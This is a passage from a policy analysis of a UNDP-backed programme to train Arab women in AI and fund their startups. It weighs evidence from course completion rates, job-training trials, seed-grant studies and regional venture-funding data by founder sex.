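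Single-country surveys are more mixed. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that frequent personal use in the United Kingdom rose between 2023 and 2024 from 9.7 to 14.7 per cent among women and from 14.3 to 20.4 per cent among men. It describes the gap as widening, because the difference grew from 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points, but women's use grew faster in proportion. At work, the gap narrowed on both measures. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 44 per cent of both men and women had used ChatGPT, though men were still ahead on Gemini, Copilot and Claude.

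Training may not close the whole gap. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers 35 European countries, men were 4.1 percentage points more likely than women to use AI at work. The gap was larger between men and women with similar education and experience. In the occupations where AI is most relevant, it was 7.5 points. In the British data, the gap was widest among people with high digital literacy who saw AI as a risk to mental health. That group may be small, but the result suggests that some women avoid AI because of what they think of it, and that training in how to write prompts would not change their minds.

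The one good figure from an Arab country, however, shows women using AI more than men. In Saudi Arabia in 2025, 52.8 per cent of women who used the internet also used AI tools, compared with 39.4 per cent of men, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia's AI Tool Usage Doubles in a Year*. Women were well ahead in using AI for study and slightly ahead in using it for programming. Part of the explanation may again be the country's many foreign men in manual jobs, who have less use for a chatbot. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that Arab women are reluctant to use AI.

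The pattern could be quite different elsewhere in the region. Even if women and men who are online used AI at the same rate, women across the Arab States would be about 15 per cent less likely than men to use it, because fewer of them are online.

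## What do large AI and coding courses achieve?

Before an online course can change a woman's working life, she has to enrol, start and complete the lessons, perhaps earn a certificate, use what she learned and, if she wants a new job, find one. Some women drop out at every step, and organisers can use the count from any step as their headline number.

Many platforms charge for certificates, so completing a course does not always earn one. One of these platforms, Coursera, already supplies UNDP's Future Skills Academy. According to *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024), anyone can follow most Coursera courses for free, but a certificate for a single course cost between $29 and $99 at the time of the study. At those prices, one certificate could use up a budget of $80 per woman, though a buyer of 99,000 certificates would presumably get a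 discount.

Suppose that 99,000 women enrol, matching UNDP's training target. One Million Arab Coders, a free online programme that the UAE launched in 2017, had a low completion rate in its first year. Dubai Future Foundation reported more than 375,000 registrations and over 22,000 completions, or about 5.9 per cent. Athey and Palikot found a low job rate among Coursera learners they followed after a course. About 13 per cent of the comparison group reported a new job related to the course within a year of finishing it. Laboratoria, which runs coding bootcamps for women in Latin America, had high rates for both. According to Americas Quarterly, more than 80 per cent of its students finished, and nearly the same percentage found relevant work within six months.

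| | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Complete the course | 5,800 | 79,200 |
| Find related work | 750 | about 63,000 |

The high result is more than 80 times the low one, and neither is a forecast. Laboratoria had about 1,600 graduates when the magazine wrote about it. It lent laptops to students who needed them and charged tuition only to those who found a job. Nobody has shown that this can work for 99,000 people. Even the low job rate may be too high, because the Coursera learners had all given the platform a link to their LinkedIn profile and were probably more eager for a new job than most.

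Both job figures also include women who would have found the same work without any course. Excluding them requires comparing participants with similar women who did not take the course.

Public figures for the steps in between, such as how many women use the skill at work, are scarce.

### What do the headline numbers count?

One Million Arab Coders is the closest precedent for the new initiative. According to the UAE Government's *One Million Coders*, the plan was for one million coders to graduate within three years, with a $1 million prize for the best. By the closing ceremony in May 2022, the one million figure referred to participants, not graduates. Dubai Future Foundation reported that the learning platform Udacity had "welcomed" more than a million Arabs, who studied for five million hours, an average of about five hours each, which is hardly enough to learn to program.

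Participants also completed about 100,000 graduation projects, according to Dubai Media Office, or roughly one for every ten people who joined. That is still a large number, and it is a better measure of what the programme achieved than the million people who joined. The foundation had also signed agreements with companies including Careem and IBM to provide job opportunities for graduates, but how many they hired does not appear to be public.

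Saudi Arabia reports that 666,000 women received training in data and AI in one year, but it has not published how much training a woman needed to be counted. Areeb Alowisheq, who leads AI research at the Saudi company Humain, told Arab News that training on this scale creates a "mass adoption layer" of informed consumers and capable operators. She was describing AI users and did not claim that they were engineers.

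Much of the Saudi training seems to come from a national programme called SAMAI. People Matters' *51% of AI learners in Saudi are women* reported that it had trained over a million citizens, of whom 51 or 52 per cent were women (the article gives both figures). That is a little over half a million women, so the 666,000 probably includes other courses. According to the Saudi data authority, 70 per cent of SAMAI's learners were in work and the other 30 per cent were in education, so these figures include nobody who was unemployed or at home with children. SAMAI reached schools and universities through the education ministry, which is an efficient way to reach very large numbers of people but a poor way to find women who have left both school and work.

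Elevate, another Saudi programme, set a target of training more than 25,000 women in emerging markets over five years. The Saudi data authority and Google Cloud started it in 2022. A UNESCO-sponsored AI ethics centre in Riyadh later opened a second phase with Microsoft, again for 25,000 women, with mentoring and certificates. The announcement of the second phase, carried by Zawya, included no results from the first. It is unclear whether the second 25,000 women are in addition to the first. The lessons are in English, so Elevate would suit rather different women from an "Arabic-first" course.

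UNDP's academy with the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation is the most relevant case, because UNDP is also a partner in the new initiative. When it launched the academy, UNDP aimed to make courses "accessible to" more than one million people in the region (*Future Skills Academy and Global Coalition for Skills*, 2024). The only sizeable result so far is that nearly 10,000 learners "benefited", in UNDP's word, in the year to October 2024. Neither figure measures how many people finish a course, because a course is accessible to anyone who could sign up, and a learner could benefit from a single lesson.

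AI Skills 4 Women is the nearest match to the initiative in size and subject. The Spanish training company Founderz runs this free online course with Microsoft in more than 13 languages. Founderz's *AI Skills 4 Women Returns After Training 57,000 Women Worldwide* says that 57,000 women "completed" the 2025 edition and, further down, that 57,000 were "trained". Founderz also says its completion rate is twice the industry average. If that average is around 10 per cent, which is common for free online courses, 57,000 completions would have required about 285,000 enrolments, but Founderz mentions no such number. The 57,000 may well include women who did not finish. The women built just over 600 AI projects, about one for every 95 women.

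Founderz had a target of 10,000 and reached 57,000 within six months. If the new initiative counts the same way, it could probably reach 99,000 well before its three years are up.

None of these programmes seems to have had an independent evaluation that followed its learners into work. Founderz cites a case study that the Schwab Foundation and the World Economic Forum presented at Davos in January 2026, but describes it as an account of the course's model, with no comparison group. Evidence on jobs therefore has to come from smaller courses.

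### Jordan: a good course, a wage voucher and few lasting jobs

The most relevant trial in an Arab country predates chatbots by more than a decade. In *Soft Skills or Hard Cash?*, Groh, Krishnan and colleagues studied about 1,350 women who graduated from eight public community colleges in Jordan in 2010. The researchers assigned the women to groups at random, so later differences between the groups should come from the programme rather than from who signed up for it.

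Some of the women received a job voucher, some an invitation to a free course, some both and the rest neither. An employer who hired a woman with a voucher received 150 dinars a month (about $210), equal to the minimum wage, for up to six months. The course lasted 45 hours over nine days and taught communication, teamwork, time management, CV writing and interview skills.

At graduation, 93 per cent of these women said they wanted to work, but 16 months later only 23 per cent of the college graduates had a job.

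*Do Wage Subsidies Provide a Stepping-Stone to Employment for Recent College Graduates?* (Groh, Krishnan and colleagues, 2016) found that the vouchers raised employment by about 40 percentage points while they lasted, or 38 in the published version. Four months after the vouchers had expired, the average gain was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Employers hired the graduates when someone else paid the minimum wage, but few kept them on at their own expense. Groh, Krishnan and colleagues argue that a few months' experience did not make the women productive enough to be worth the minimum wage to a firm.

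Outside the capital, women with vouchers still had an advantage of 8.5 points at the last survey in the working paper. Groh and colleagues suspected that this was mostly because they had taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to women without vouchers.

The Jordanian course had no effect on employment on average, and a later survey, 27 months after it ended, did not find one either. There was a weak gain outside Amman at 14 months, which may again have been displacement. The course did improve the women's outlook on life and reduce depression, and almost all of them gave every part of it the top rating. High satisfaction, such as the 100 per cent that UN Women reports for its AI School, therefore does not show that a course helps women find work.

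The team asked academics and development professionals to predict the results, and they had expected somewhat more from the training. Only 373 of the women invited took part, which brought the cost to about $400 per participant. This is more than the $370 per woman that a budget the size of UNDP's Qatar programme would allow, and those 45 hours were in a classroom with a trainer.

The results from Jordan may not fully apply to an AI course. The women there already had a vocational diploma, often in administration or nursing, and the course added interview practice and teamwork. An employer who cannot find anyone to clean up a dataset might react differently to a woman who can. But the trial is a serious warning for the lower tiers, where a beginner would learn something useful that many other applicants can also learn in a few weeks.

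### Coding courses that did lead to jobs

Trials of technical courses have had better results. Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, tested a part-time bootcamp for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. It improved their coding and made them more likely to find a job in technology. Those jobs were more likely to offer flexible hours and work from home, and the women in them were more satisfied. The researchers followed up only shortly after the course, but their data included the first months of the pandemic. The women who had won a place coped better with the downturn in those months than those who had not.

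According to a public trial register entry (Aramburu et al., 2020), 803 women were eligible for the bootcamp, and a lottery gave 402 of them a place and a scholarship for 60 to 80 per cent of the fees. The course took 170 hours over four months, and by the end students could build complex web pages. It also included training in how to apply for jobs and access to a job bank of employers connected to the providers. The trial cannot separate the effect of the coding lessons from the effect of the help with finding work.

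Two Polish trials come closer to separating these. For *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (2022, revised January 2026), Athey and Palikot worked with Dare IT, an organisation that helps women into technology. Its mentoring programme pairs each woman with a senior woman in the industry for four months of weekly sessions. For the trial, 151 mentors each chose two applicants they would be glad to mentor, and a lottery decided which one got the place. Twelve months later, 61 per cent of the mentored women had a technology job, compared with 46 per cent of the others. The sample is small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 percentage points.

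The other programme, called Challenges, was online and cost about $15 per person. Every two weeks for three months, the women received a realistic task in app design or web programming, with feedback from an expert, and they finished with a project to show employers. After a year, 38 per cent of the women who had won a place by lottery had a technology job, compared with 27 per cent of those who had lost. The 38 per cent figure is based on all the winners, including the 22 per cent who never handed in any work.

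At $15 each, 99,000 places would cost about $1.5 million, and if the effect were the same size, about 11,000 more women would get technology jobs. This is the most optimistic estimate the trials allow, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Applicants to Challenges had to declare an advanced command of the software and fairly good English before they started. The programme helped women prove a skill they already had, while a beginner in Sana'a or Algiers would first have to learn it.

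Neither programme clearly raised the share of women who found a new job of any kind. About half of the gain from mentoring came from women who waited for a technology job instead of taking other work. This is a good result for Poland, but it would be less valuable in Jordan or Egypt, where many graduates have no paid work.

The effects varied widely among women. Mentoring raised mothers' employment in technology by 35 percentage points, to 59 per cent, compared with 7 points for women without children, though there were fewer than 40 mothers in each group. It also seemed to help women in small towns more than women in Warsaw. Challenges greatly helped women with less than five years' work experience but had no measurable effect on those with more. Employers can learn little about an applicant from a short work history, and a portfolio gives them more evidence.

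The mentoring trial also shows that a programme that selects its trainees carefully can report a high job rate even if its training adds nothing. Among applicants whom mentors had picked but who lost the lottery, 43 per cent had a technology job after about a year, compared with 19 per cent of those whom no mentor had picked. That gap is larger than the effect of the mentoring itself.

### What is an online certificate worth?

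Certificates alone do not seem to impress employers. Before designing Challenges, Athey and Palikot interviewed hiring managers at 12 Polish technology firms. The managers were sceptical of generic online certificates but said a practical project could change their minds.

The study of Coursera learners was a far larger test of certificates, covering 880,000 people who had recently finished a course in business or computing and who either lived in a developing country or had no degree. A random half received messages urging them to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, with a button that let them do so in two clicks. Among the roughly 40,000 learners whose profiles the researchers could check, 17 per cent of the comparison group reported a new job within a year. The messages raised this share by 1 percentage point, with a larger effect for people whose job prospects had looked worse.

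An increase of one percentage point is small, but the messages cost almost nothing. If they had the same effect in the new initiative, about 800 more women would find a new job with 79,200 completions, or about 60 with 5,800. The messages would not help women without a LinkedIn profile.

Athey and Palikot measured the value of showing a certificate. Their trial can't show the value of the training itself, because everyone in it had already completed a course. Most of the courses were short, and only about 1 per cent of the certificates came from the longer professional programmes, which might count for more with an employer.

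### Does training in generative AI help women?

Most trials of AI training from 2025 and 2026 measure what people know, how confident they feel or how often they use the tools, usually within minutes or weeks of the training. They do not follow participants long enough to see whether they find jobs.

Even very short training changes how people rate their own knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults did an exercise, playing a language model being trained. They then averaged 55.2 on a scale of self-reported AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a group that had done something else. It is not known whether the difference lasted.

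*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) went further and looked at grades. Students on an introductory programming course received one of four versions of a brief lesson in asking a chatbot for help that teaches them something, instead of a finished answer. Their prompts improved, and their confidence rose by 0.17 points with the simplest version and by at least 0.6 points with the other three. Six weeks later, students in all four groups reported using the technique more than once a week. But the groups did equally well in the final exam, so the fuller versions would have looked more successful than the simplest one if judged by a questionnaire, but not if judged by the exam.

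There is decent evidence that training matters more to women than to men. Chicago Booth describes research that compared Danish men and women in the same professions and workplaces. Women who faced an obstacle to using ChatGPT most often named a lack of training. Empirical Economics of AI, summarizing a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, reports that training by employers narrowed a 13-point gap between men's and women's use of chatbots. The same study found no net gain in earnings from using them. So training can lead more women to use AI without raising their pay, at least in a rich country in the first years of the technology.

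Otis and colleagues found that equal access does not close the gap between men and women by itself. Familiarity with similar technology seems to help, though. In the Italian survey *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), experience with other language technologies was the strongest predictor of who had adopted generative AI. The gap between men and women was also 5 percentage points among people under 35, compared with 17 among those over 65. These are only associations, but they suggest that younger women need less persuading than older women.

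It is less clear how women with AI skills fare when they look for work. *Time to Close the Gender Gap?* reports a field experiment on the freelance platform Upwork that tested whether generative AI skills would narrow the gap between men's and women's applications for IT jobs. Early evidence suggested that the skills widened it. If this result holds, training equal numbers of men and women would not be enough to close the gap. Graduates of a women-only programme will still compete with men for jobs, even though they were not compared with them in the classroom.

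Training specifically for AI work may not be the best choice either. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues of American workers who had lost their jobs. Retraining helped those from occupations that AI is likely to affect, but those who targeted AI-intensive occupations gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. The workers chose their own courses, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The gains came mostly in years when employers were short of staff, which fits the Jordanian result.

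Two trials may provide better evidence, but neither seems to have published results yet. Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, registered a trial that offers a generative AI course to half of a group of owners of very small businesses and measures their use of AI and their business results six months later. Baheti et al. (2026), in *RCT of an Investment Readiness Program for Women Entrepreneurs*, plan to offer some women in Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan training in AI tools. A finished study of university-led AI training for small firms, *AI Business Applications Training and Business Outcomes* (2025), measures only associations, so it cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the ambition of the owners who took it.

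Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Digital Tools for Women's Skills Development and Economic Empowerment* (2026) reviewed trials of digital training for women in poorer countries. It found several promising approaches but not enough evidence on which ones work best, or for whom.

### What would carry over to the Arab States?

In the courses that led to jobs, students practised a specific technical skill for months and came away with something an employer could check or an introduction to someone who was hiring. The introductions came through a job bank at the bootcamps in Argentina and Colombia, and through mentors' contacts in Poland. Mentoring in Poland added about 50 LinkedIn connections per woman, while Challenges added none, so the effect of Challenges probably came from the portfolio.

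A format designed for women may also help. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (Chun, Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared students at LaunchCode, an American coding school. Those who completed a women's course or an intensive course were more likely to work in STEM three years later than similar students who completed the standard course. Places were not assigned by lottery, and the comparison covers only students who finished, so keener students may account for some of the difference.

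Of these features, a portfolio would be the easiest to add to a course for 99,000 women. One-to-one mentoring would be close to impossible. If each mentor followed the Polish model and took three women a year, one after another, 33,000 trainees a year would need 11,000 mentors. Women in AI has only about 13,000 members worldwide, even by the higher estimate. Finding 1,100 mentors a year, enough for a tenth of the trainees, would be hard but might be possible. The Polish results suggest choosing senior mentors, because women whose mentors had managerial experience gained 26 points, while the rest had no measurable gain.

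The partners would also have to decide which applicants get mentors. Many of the most impressive applicants would find work without one. In Poland, the more experienced mentors tended to pick women with weaker prospects, and those women gained more.

There is little evidence from the region. The World Bank studied coding bootcamps in Beirut, Nairobi and Medellín, but it ran a randomised trial only in Medellín. It held focus groups in the other two cities, partly because their bootcamp markets were less mature. The best evidence still comes from Jordan, where the labour market was very different from Poland's. In Poland, technology wages were growing by 9 per cent a year, and more than a quarter of the women who lost the Challenges lottery still found a technology job, whereas in Jordan fewer than a quarter of the graduates had any job.

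Where jobs are that scarce, better training may mostly change which women get them. The Gulf has more employers and more money, so it is probably closer to the Polish case, at least for women who can take a job there. Elsewhere, family duties and restrictions on travel would also keep some capable graduates at home, and employers may want fewer junior staff than those in Warsaw did in 2022.

Remote work could change this comparison. The Polish researchers did not count freelancing or self-employment as a new job. This probably excluded few people in Poland, but freelancing might be the most realistic result of a good course in a town like Irbid, where local employers are few and a client abroad pays in dollars. An evaluation that used the Polish definition would not count it.

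## Do accelerators and seed grants help women's companies?

UNDP supports its case for the startup track with a single comparison, that women-led startups in the region raised $3 million in July 2025 while men-led startups raised $774 million. The figures come from Wamda's *MENA startup funding soars to $783 million in July 2025* (2025). Wamda covers startups in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) and has its own investment arm. It classes companies as "female-led" if they have no male founder. Eight such companies raised money that month, compared with 43 founded only by men. Teams of men and women raised another $5.8 million.

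UNDP quoted the figures correctly, but one month is a poor guide because a few very large deals can make up most of the total. Two companies, Ninja and XPANCEO, took more than half of July's money. In August, women-led startups raised $72.3 million and men-led ones $263.5 million, according to Wamda's *MENA startup funding drops to $337 million in August 2025* (2025). Nearly all of the women's money went to Gathern, a Saudi holiday rental platform that raised $72 million, as TechRound reported. In September, funding for women-led startups fell back to $1.1 million across four deals, against $3.3 billion for men-led ones (Wamda, 2025). Men-led startups therefore raised about 260 times as much as women-led ones in July, under 4 times as much in August and 3,000 times as much in September. UNDP may have used July because it was the latest month available when the proposal was first drafted.

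### What do longer periods show?

Wamda's *2025 Year in Review* gives full-year figures for 2025. The 2026 totals come from four shorter reports, which cover the first half of the year (Wamda, *MENA startups raise $1.7 billion in H1 2026 despite regional uncertainty*, 2026), the third quarter (Abdel Azim, *MENA startup funding jumps to $1.65 billion in Q3*, 2026), October (Abdel Azim, *MENA startup funding plunges 96% to $40 million in October 2026*, 2026) and November (Abdel Azim, *MENA startup funding surges to $681 million as Saudi Arabia drives recovery*, 2026).

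| Period | Women only | Mixed teams | Men only | Women-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $167.8m | $256m | about $7bn | 2.2% |
| January–June 2026 | $2.5m | roughly $80m | $1.6bn | 0.14% |
| July–September 2026 | $12.7m | $15.9m | $1.62bn | 0.8% |
| October 2026 | $0.2m together with mixed teams | (see left) | $39.8m | at most 0.5% |
| November 2026 | $1.6m | $52.3m | $627.2m | 0.2% |

Companies founded only by women raised at most $17 million of about $4.1 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, or 0.4 per cent. Their share in July 2025 also happened to be 0.4 per cent, so UNDP's figure gives a fair impression.

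Women-led startups raised an unusually large amount in 2025, mostly because of a few deals. Arab News' *Startup Wrap* put their total for the first half at $84.5 million. Together with Gathern's $72 million, that made up 93 per cent of the year's total. Much of the first-half money probably came from one Saudi debt deal in January. *VC funding in decline for female-led Mena startups* (Hamill-Stewart, 2025) found that, excluding January, women-led startups had raised barely $700,000 by mid-May. Their share of funding had fallen from 2.2 per cent in 2020 to under 0.5 per cent in 2023, then recovered to 1.2 per cent in 2024.

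These totals are rough. When a company doesn't disclose what it raised, Wamda assumes $100,000 for an early deal and $1 million for a later one. The $200,000 for two companies in October 2026 may well be two of these assumed amounts. Lucy Chow of the investor group 2022 Female Angels told Hamill-Stewart that Wamda also misses money from private angel investors, crowdfunding and international charities, which some women may rely on. More than half of the 2025 total was debt, most of it lent to a few financial technology (fintech) companies.

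The treatment of mixed teams matters even more. Fortune (2026) reports that all-female teams in the United States received about 2 per cent of venture capital in 2022, and that the share rises to 18.4 per cent when mixed teams are included. In MENA in 2025, the equivalent figures were 2.2 and 5.6 per cent. The region was about level with the United States for all-female teams, at least in that good year, but far behind when mixed teams were included. If the initiative admits women with male co-founders, their ventures will probably find it easier to raise money.

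### Why do women raise so little?

Fewer women than men start companies, but this can explain only part of the funding gap. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, says that women lead about 14 per cent of the region's startups. In the third quarter of 2026, women-only companies made 11 per cent of the deals but received 0.8 per cent of the money. Their average deal was about $0.8 million, compared with $14 million for men. Without three huge Saudi fintech deals, the men's average would still have been nearly ten times the women's.

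Women may also start companies in fields that attract less money. Fintech deals averaged about $31 million in 2025, whereas 35 health technology companies raised just under $50 million in total, or about $1.4 million each. A woman who founds a clinic app will usually raise less than a man who founds a lending company, even if investors treat both fairly. Wamda doesn't break down its figures by both sector and founders' sex, so it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains.

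Investor bias is a third possibility. Sophie Smith, who runs the health company Nabta Health, told Hamill-Stewart that governments should mandate fairer funding, and Chow wants more women "writing checks". Funding totals cannot prove bias because they do not compare similar companies. The Wilson Center claims that startups led by women outperform all-male ones by over 60 per cent on return on investment, which would suggest that investors are passing up good companies. It would not show that women founders are better on average, because if investors are stricter with women, those who get funding will be an unusually strong group.

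Finally, women in the Arab States have fewer useful business contacts than men and are half as likely to be involved in entrepreneurship, according to *Women Innovators Inspire at 4YFN 2024* (Colville and Wolverton, 2024). In some countries, legal limits on access to credit and property also make it harder to start a company without outside investors.

An accelerator could help women who lack contacts and know-how, and a grant could help those who lack cash. Neither would do much about investors who prefer men or about the sectors women choose.

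### What can a seed grant do?

A new company usually has nothing to offer a bank as security, and investors want to see a product and some customers first. A seed grant pays for early work, such as building a prototype or hiring a first employee. It should help most when lack of money is the founder's main obstacle. If she could have raised the money elsewhere, the grant will mostly replace that funding.

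The best evidence for grants comes from Nigeria. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, studied YouWiN!, a government business plan competition that drew almost 24,000 applications in its first year. The organisers offered 6,000 applicants a four-day course in writing a business plan. They gave grants to the applicants with the highest-scoring plans, then chose 729 more winners by lottery from 1,841 semi-finalists. Winners received about $50,000 each, in four instalments that depended on meeting basic milestones.

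Three years after applying, lottery winners who had planned a new firm were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running a business. They were also 23 points more likely to have a firm with ten or more workers; 11 per cent of the losers had one. Among applicants who already owned a firm, winning raised the firm's chance of surviving by 20 points and its chance of having ten or more workers by 21. The effects were smaller but still significant in 2016, during an economic crisis and more than three years after the last payments.

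Money seems to have made the difference, because the winners bought equipment and hired people but had no more mentors, contacts or confidence than the losers. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, the competition also created jobs more cost-effectively than large government schemes.

Fewer than one in five YouWiN! applicants were women, so its main results are mostly about men and are weaker evidence for women. Its grants were also 50 to 500 times as large as those in the earlier trials that McKenzie reviewed.

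Very small grants have a worse record with women. In Sri Lanka, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff gave owners of tiny businesses the equivalent of $100 or $200, which raised men's profits on average but not women's. This is probably because women often put the money into their husbands' businesses, as Bernhardt, Field and colleagues (2019) found in *Household Matters*. When a woman's business was the only one in the household, she gained about as much as men did. AI startups are very different from these businesses, but the finding is a good argument for paying grants into a company account, in instalments as work gets done.

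### What can an accelerator add?

Accelerator mentors help founders improve their product and sales before they pitch to investors. Acceptance into the programme can also serve as a recommendation, because an investor who has never heard of a founder may trust the programme that chose her.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018), in *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, studied Start-Up Chile, a government-backed programme that gave young companies cash and shared office space. Some companies also received schooling in how to run a startup. The researchers compared companies that had just made the cut with companies that had just missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. They found that schooling combined with cash and office space significantly improved performance, but found no evidence that cash and space helped on their own.

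An earlier version of the study, *Business Accelerators*, offers speculative reasons why schooling might help. Founders may gain credibility with outsiders, confidence and practical knowledge, and regular reviews may force them to think through their plans.

Cash alone did nothing in Chile but did a lot in Nigeria. One difference is that everyone in the Nigerian lottery, including the losers, had already taken the business plan course, so McKenzie measured what money adds to some training. Many Nigerian firms could also grow by buying a machine and hiring someone to run it, whereas a software startup first has to find out whether anyone wants its product, which takes more than money. Training without money can fail too. McKenzie cites a small competition in Ghana that gave its winners individual training but no cash and had no significant effect on growth. It therefore seems best to give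 the same companies both a grant and serious teaching.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business, and Village Capital, which runs accelerators, studied startups in emerging markets in *Venture Capital and the Gender Financing Gap* (2020). They found that accelerators tended to widen the gap between men and women in equity, the money investors pay for a share of a company. Men's ventures raised more equity after taking part, and women's did not see a comparable increase. Startups were not assigned to accelerators at random, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is what one would expect if accelerators improve everyone's pitch and then send them all to investors who favour men.

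A women-only accelerator cannot favour men among its participants, but investors at the financing exhibitions will still compare its graduates with men's companies. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi reinforce startup funding dominance as Mena surges past 2024 totals* (2025) reports that investors want more targeted accelerators and women-focused funds to close the gap. The IFC study gives reason to expect more from the funds than from the accelerators.

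### Could an AI adviser replace some of the mentors?

AI advice is cheap enough to offer to every founder. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested it in Kenya by giving some small-business owners, chosen at random, a WhatsApp assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

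Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. A struggling shopkeeper who follows a chatbot's advice to cut her prices or pay for advertising can easily lose money.

Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 and probably give better advice. But an owner still has to judge which of ten sensible ideas suits her business, and a human mentor could help with that. It would make sense for the initiative to let strong founders use the AI adviser with few restrictions and to have a mentor check the advice it gives weaker ones.

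Later research looks more at who starts companies than at the effect of advice, and most of it is not based on trials. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) found both positive and negative effects. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) estimated that areas with high levels of AI gained about eight extra small firms per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while fewer large firms started there. This is probably because AI does some of the marketing and programming that founders once had to pay for. If so, a small grant should buy more now than in 2012.

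*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that more people now start ventures alone, but teams account for a growing share of the most successful ones. This is mildly encouraging for a programme that expects an average of five women per venture, provided the women in each venture actually work as a team.

### What became of UNDP's earlier founders?

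UNDP has run a similar but much smaller programme before. Its regional hub in Amman started the Women Innovators Programme in 2021 with Four Years From Now, the startup platform of the mobile operators' association GSMA. According to Colville and Wolverton, who worked on innovation at the hub, it supported over 80 women from 16 countries in its first three years. The women received masterclasses, help with pitching, introductions to investors and more than 700 hours of individual mentoring, or about nine hours each. Colville and Wolverton do not list grants among the benefits.

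Four founders pitched at a technology fair in Barcelona in early 2024. Two ran Algerian companies, one in data and one in payments. Another ran Daraty, a Syrian company that teaches electronics to children, and the fourth ran an online school for displaced Syrians. UNDP was about to open applications for a fourth round.

There appears to be no public record of what happened to the 80 or so companies after that. UNDP's account covers hours of mentoring and a warm reception in Barcelona, but not how many companies survived, hired anyone or raised money. A simple survey of the founders would be cheap, and the partners could learn a good deal from it before they start again with 1,000 women.

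The new track would be about 12 times as large per year. At nine hours of mentoring per woman, it would need around 9,000 hours. UNDP describes the earlier group as both 80 women and 80 startups, which is one woman per company, so it has little experience with teams of five.

### What would 200 ventures need?

Giving every venture a grant as large as those in Nigeria would cost US$10 million, more than UNDP's whole US$8 million budget for its scheme for established digital companies. If the effects were also as large, about 74 more ventures would be operating after three years, and 46 more would have at least ten workers. This estimate is optimistic, because YouWiN! chose its semi-finalists from thousands of applicants and most of them were not starting technology companies.

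Grants of $10,000 would be much cheaper, but a venture with five women would get only $2,000 for each of them. That might pay for software and a few months of part-time work, but hardly for a salary in Dubai. The $2 million needed for 200 of these grants could instead fund 40 grants of $50,000. A sensible compromise would be to give all 200 ventures a small first payment and keep most of the money for those that reach agreed milestones, such as a first paying customer.

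Follow-on funding is likely to be the harder problem. The average women-only deal in 2026 was about $500,000. If half the ventures each tried to raise that much over three years, together they would need nearly $17 million a year, roughly what all women-only startups in the region raised in the first 11 months of 2026. The initiative would have to double that market or take money from other women founders. A dedicated fund, or investors who commit money before the exhibitions, would therefore help more than extra pitching practice.

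AI startups in general don't get much funding either. Wamda counted only 42 deals for AI companies in the region in 2025, worth $147.5 million, and 22 of them, worth $112.5 million, were in the UAE. The initiative plans to support 67 ventures a year. Some would count under other sectors, as an AI tool for clinics might count as health technology, but many would compete for the same few investors.

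A founder's location will matter at least as much as the quality of her venture. Startups in Saudi Arabia and the UAE raised about 93 per cent of the region's funding in 2025. Founders in the UAE also have local support, such as an AI course for 25 businesswomen that Emarat Al Youm reported in November 2026. Jordan's startups raised $10 million in 22 deals, Sudan's raised $41,000 in eight, and Syria's raised $8,000 in one. Funding in Syria shows signs of recovery, with three startups raising $365,000 in October 2026. Even so, a founder in Damascus or Khartoum will probably gain more from a second grant and paying customers abroad than from a place at an investors' exhibition.

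## What besides skills keeps women out of work, and can policy change it?

A new skill leads to a job only if nothing else stands in the way. The argument that training will bring more Arab women into AI work therefore depends on several premises, and any of them could be false for a particular woman:

| Premise | When it fails |
|---|---|
| She lacks a skill that employers want, and the course teaches it | She is already qualified, or too many other applicants have the same skill |
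| Someone is hiring for that work | The private sector creates few jobs of any kind |
| The employer can and will hire a woman | The law closes the job to women, or the firm thinks hiring them costs too much |
| She can get to work | She has no safe or affordable transport |
| Someone else can look after her children | There is no nursery nearby, or it would take most of her pay |
| Her family agrees | Her husband or father objects, or worries about what other people will think |

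If each premise apart from the one about skills held for 70 per cent of women, independently of the others, only 17 per cent of women could take an AI job once they had the skill. Solving the transport problem for everyone would raise this to 24 per cent. These figures are made up, and real obstacles overlap, but the example shows how a good course can have little effect on employment, and why removing a single obstacle may seem to achieve little until others are removed too.

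The premise that skills lead to work looks doubtful for education in general. Many of the region's women have degrees but no job, a pattern economists call the "MENA paradox" (Assaad, Lassassi and colleagues, *Explaining the MENA Paradox*, 2020). An AI course is more specific than a degree and might do better, but the women who take it would face the same obstacles.

### Are there enough jobs that women want?

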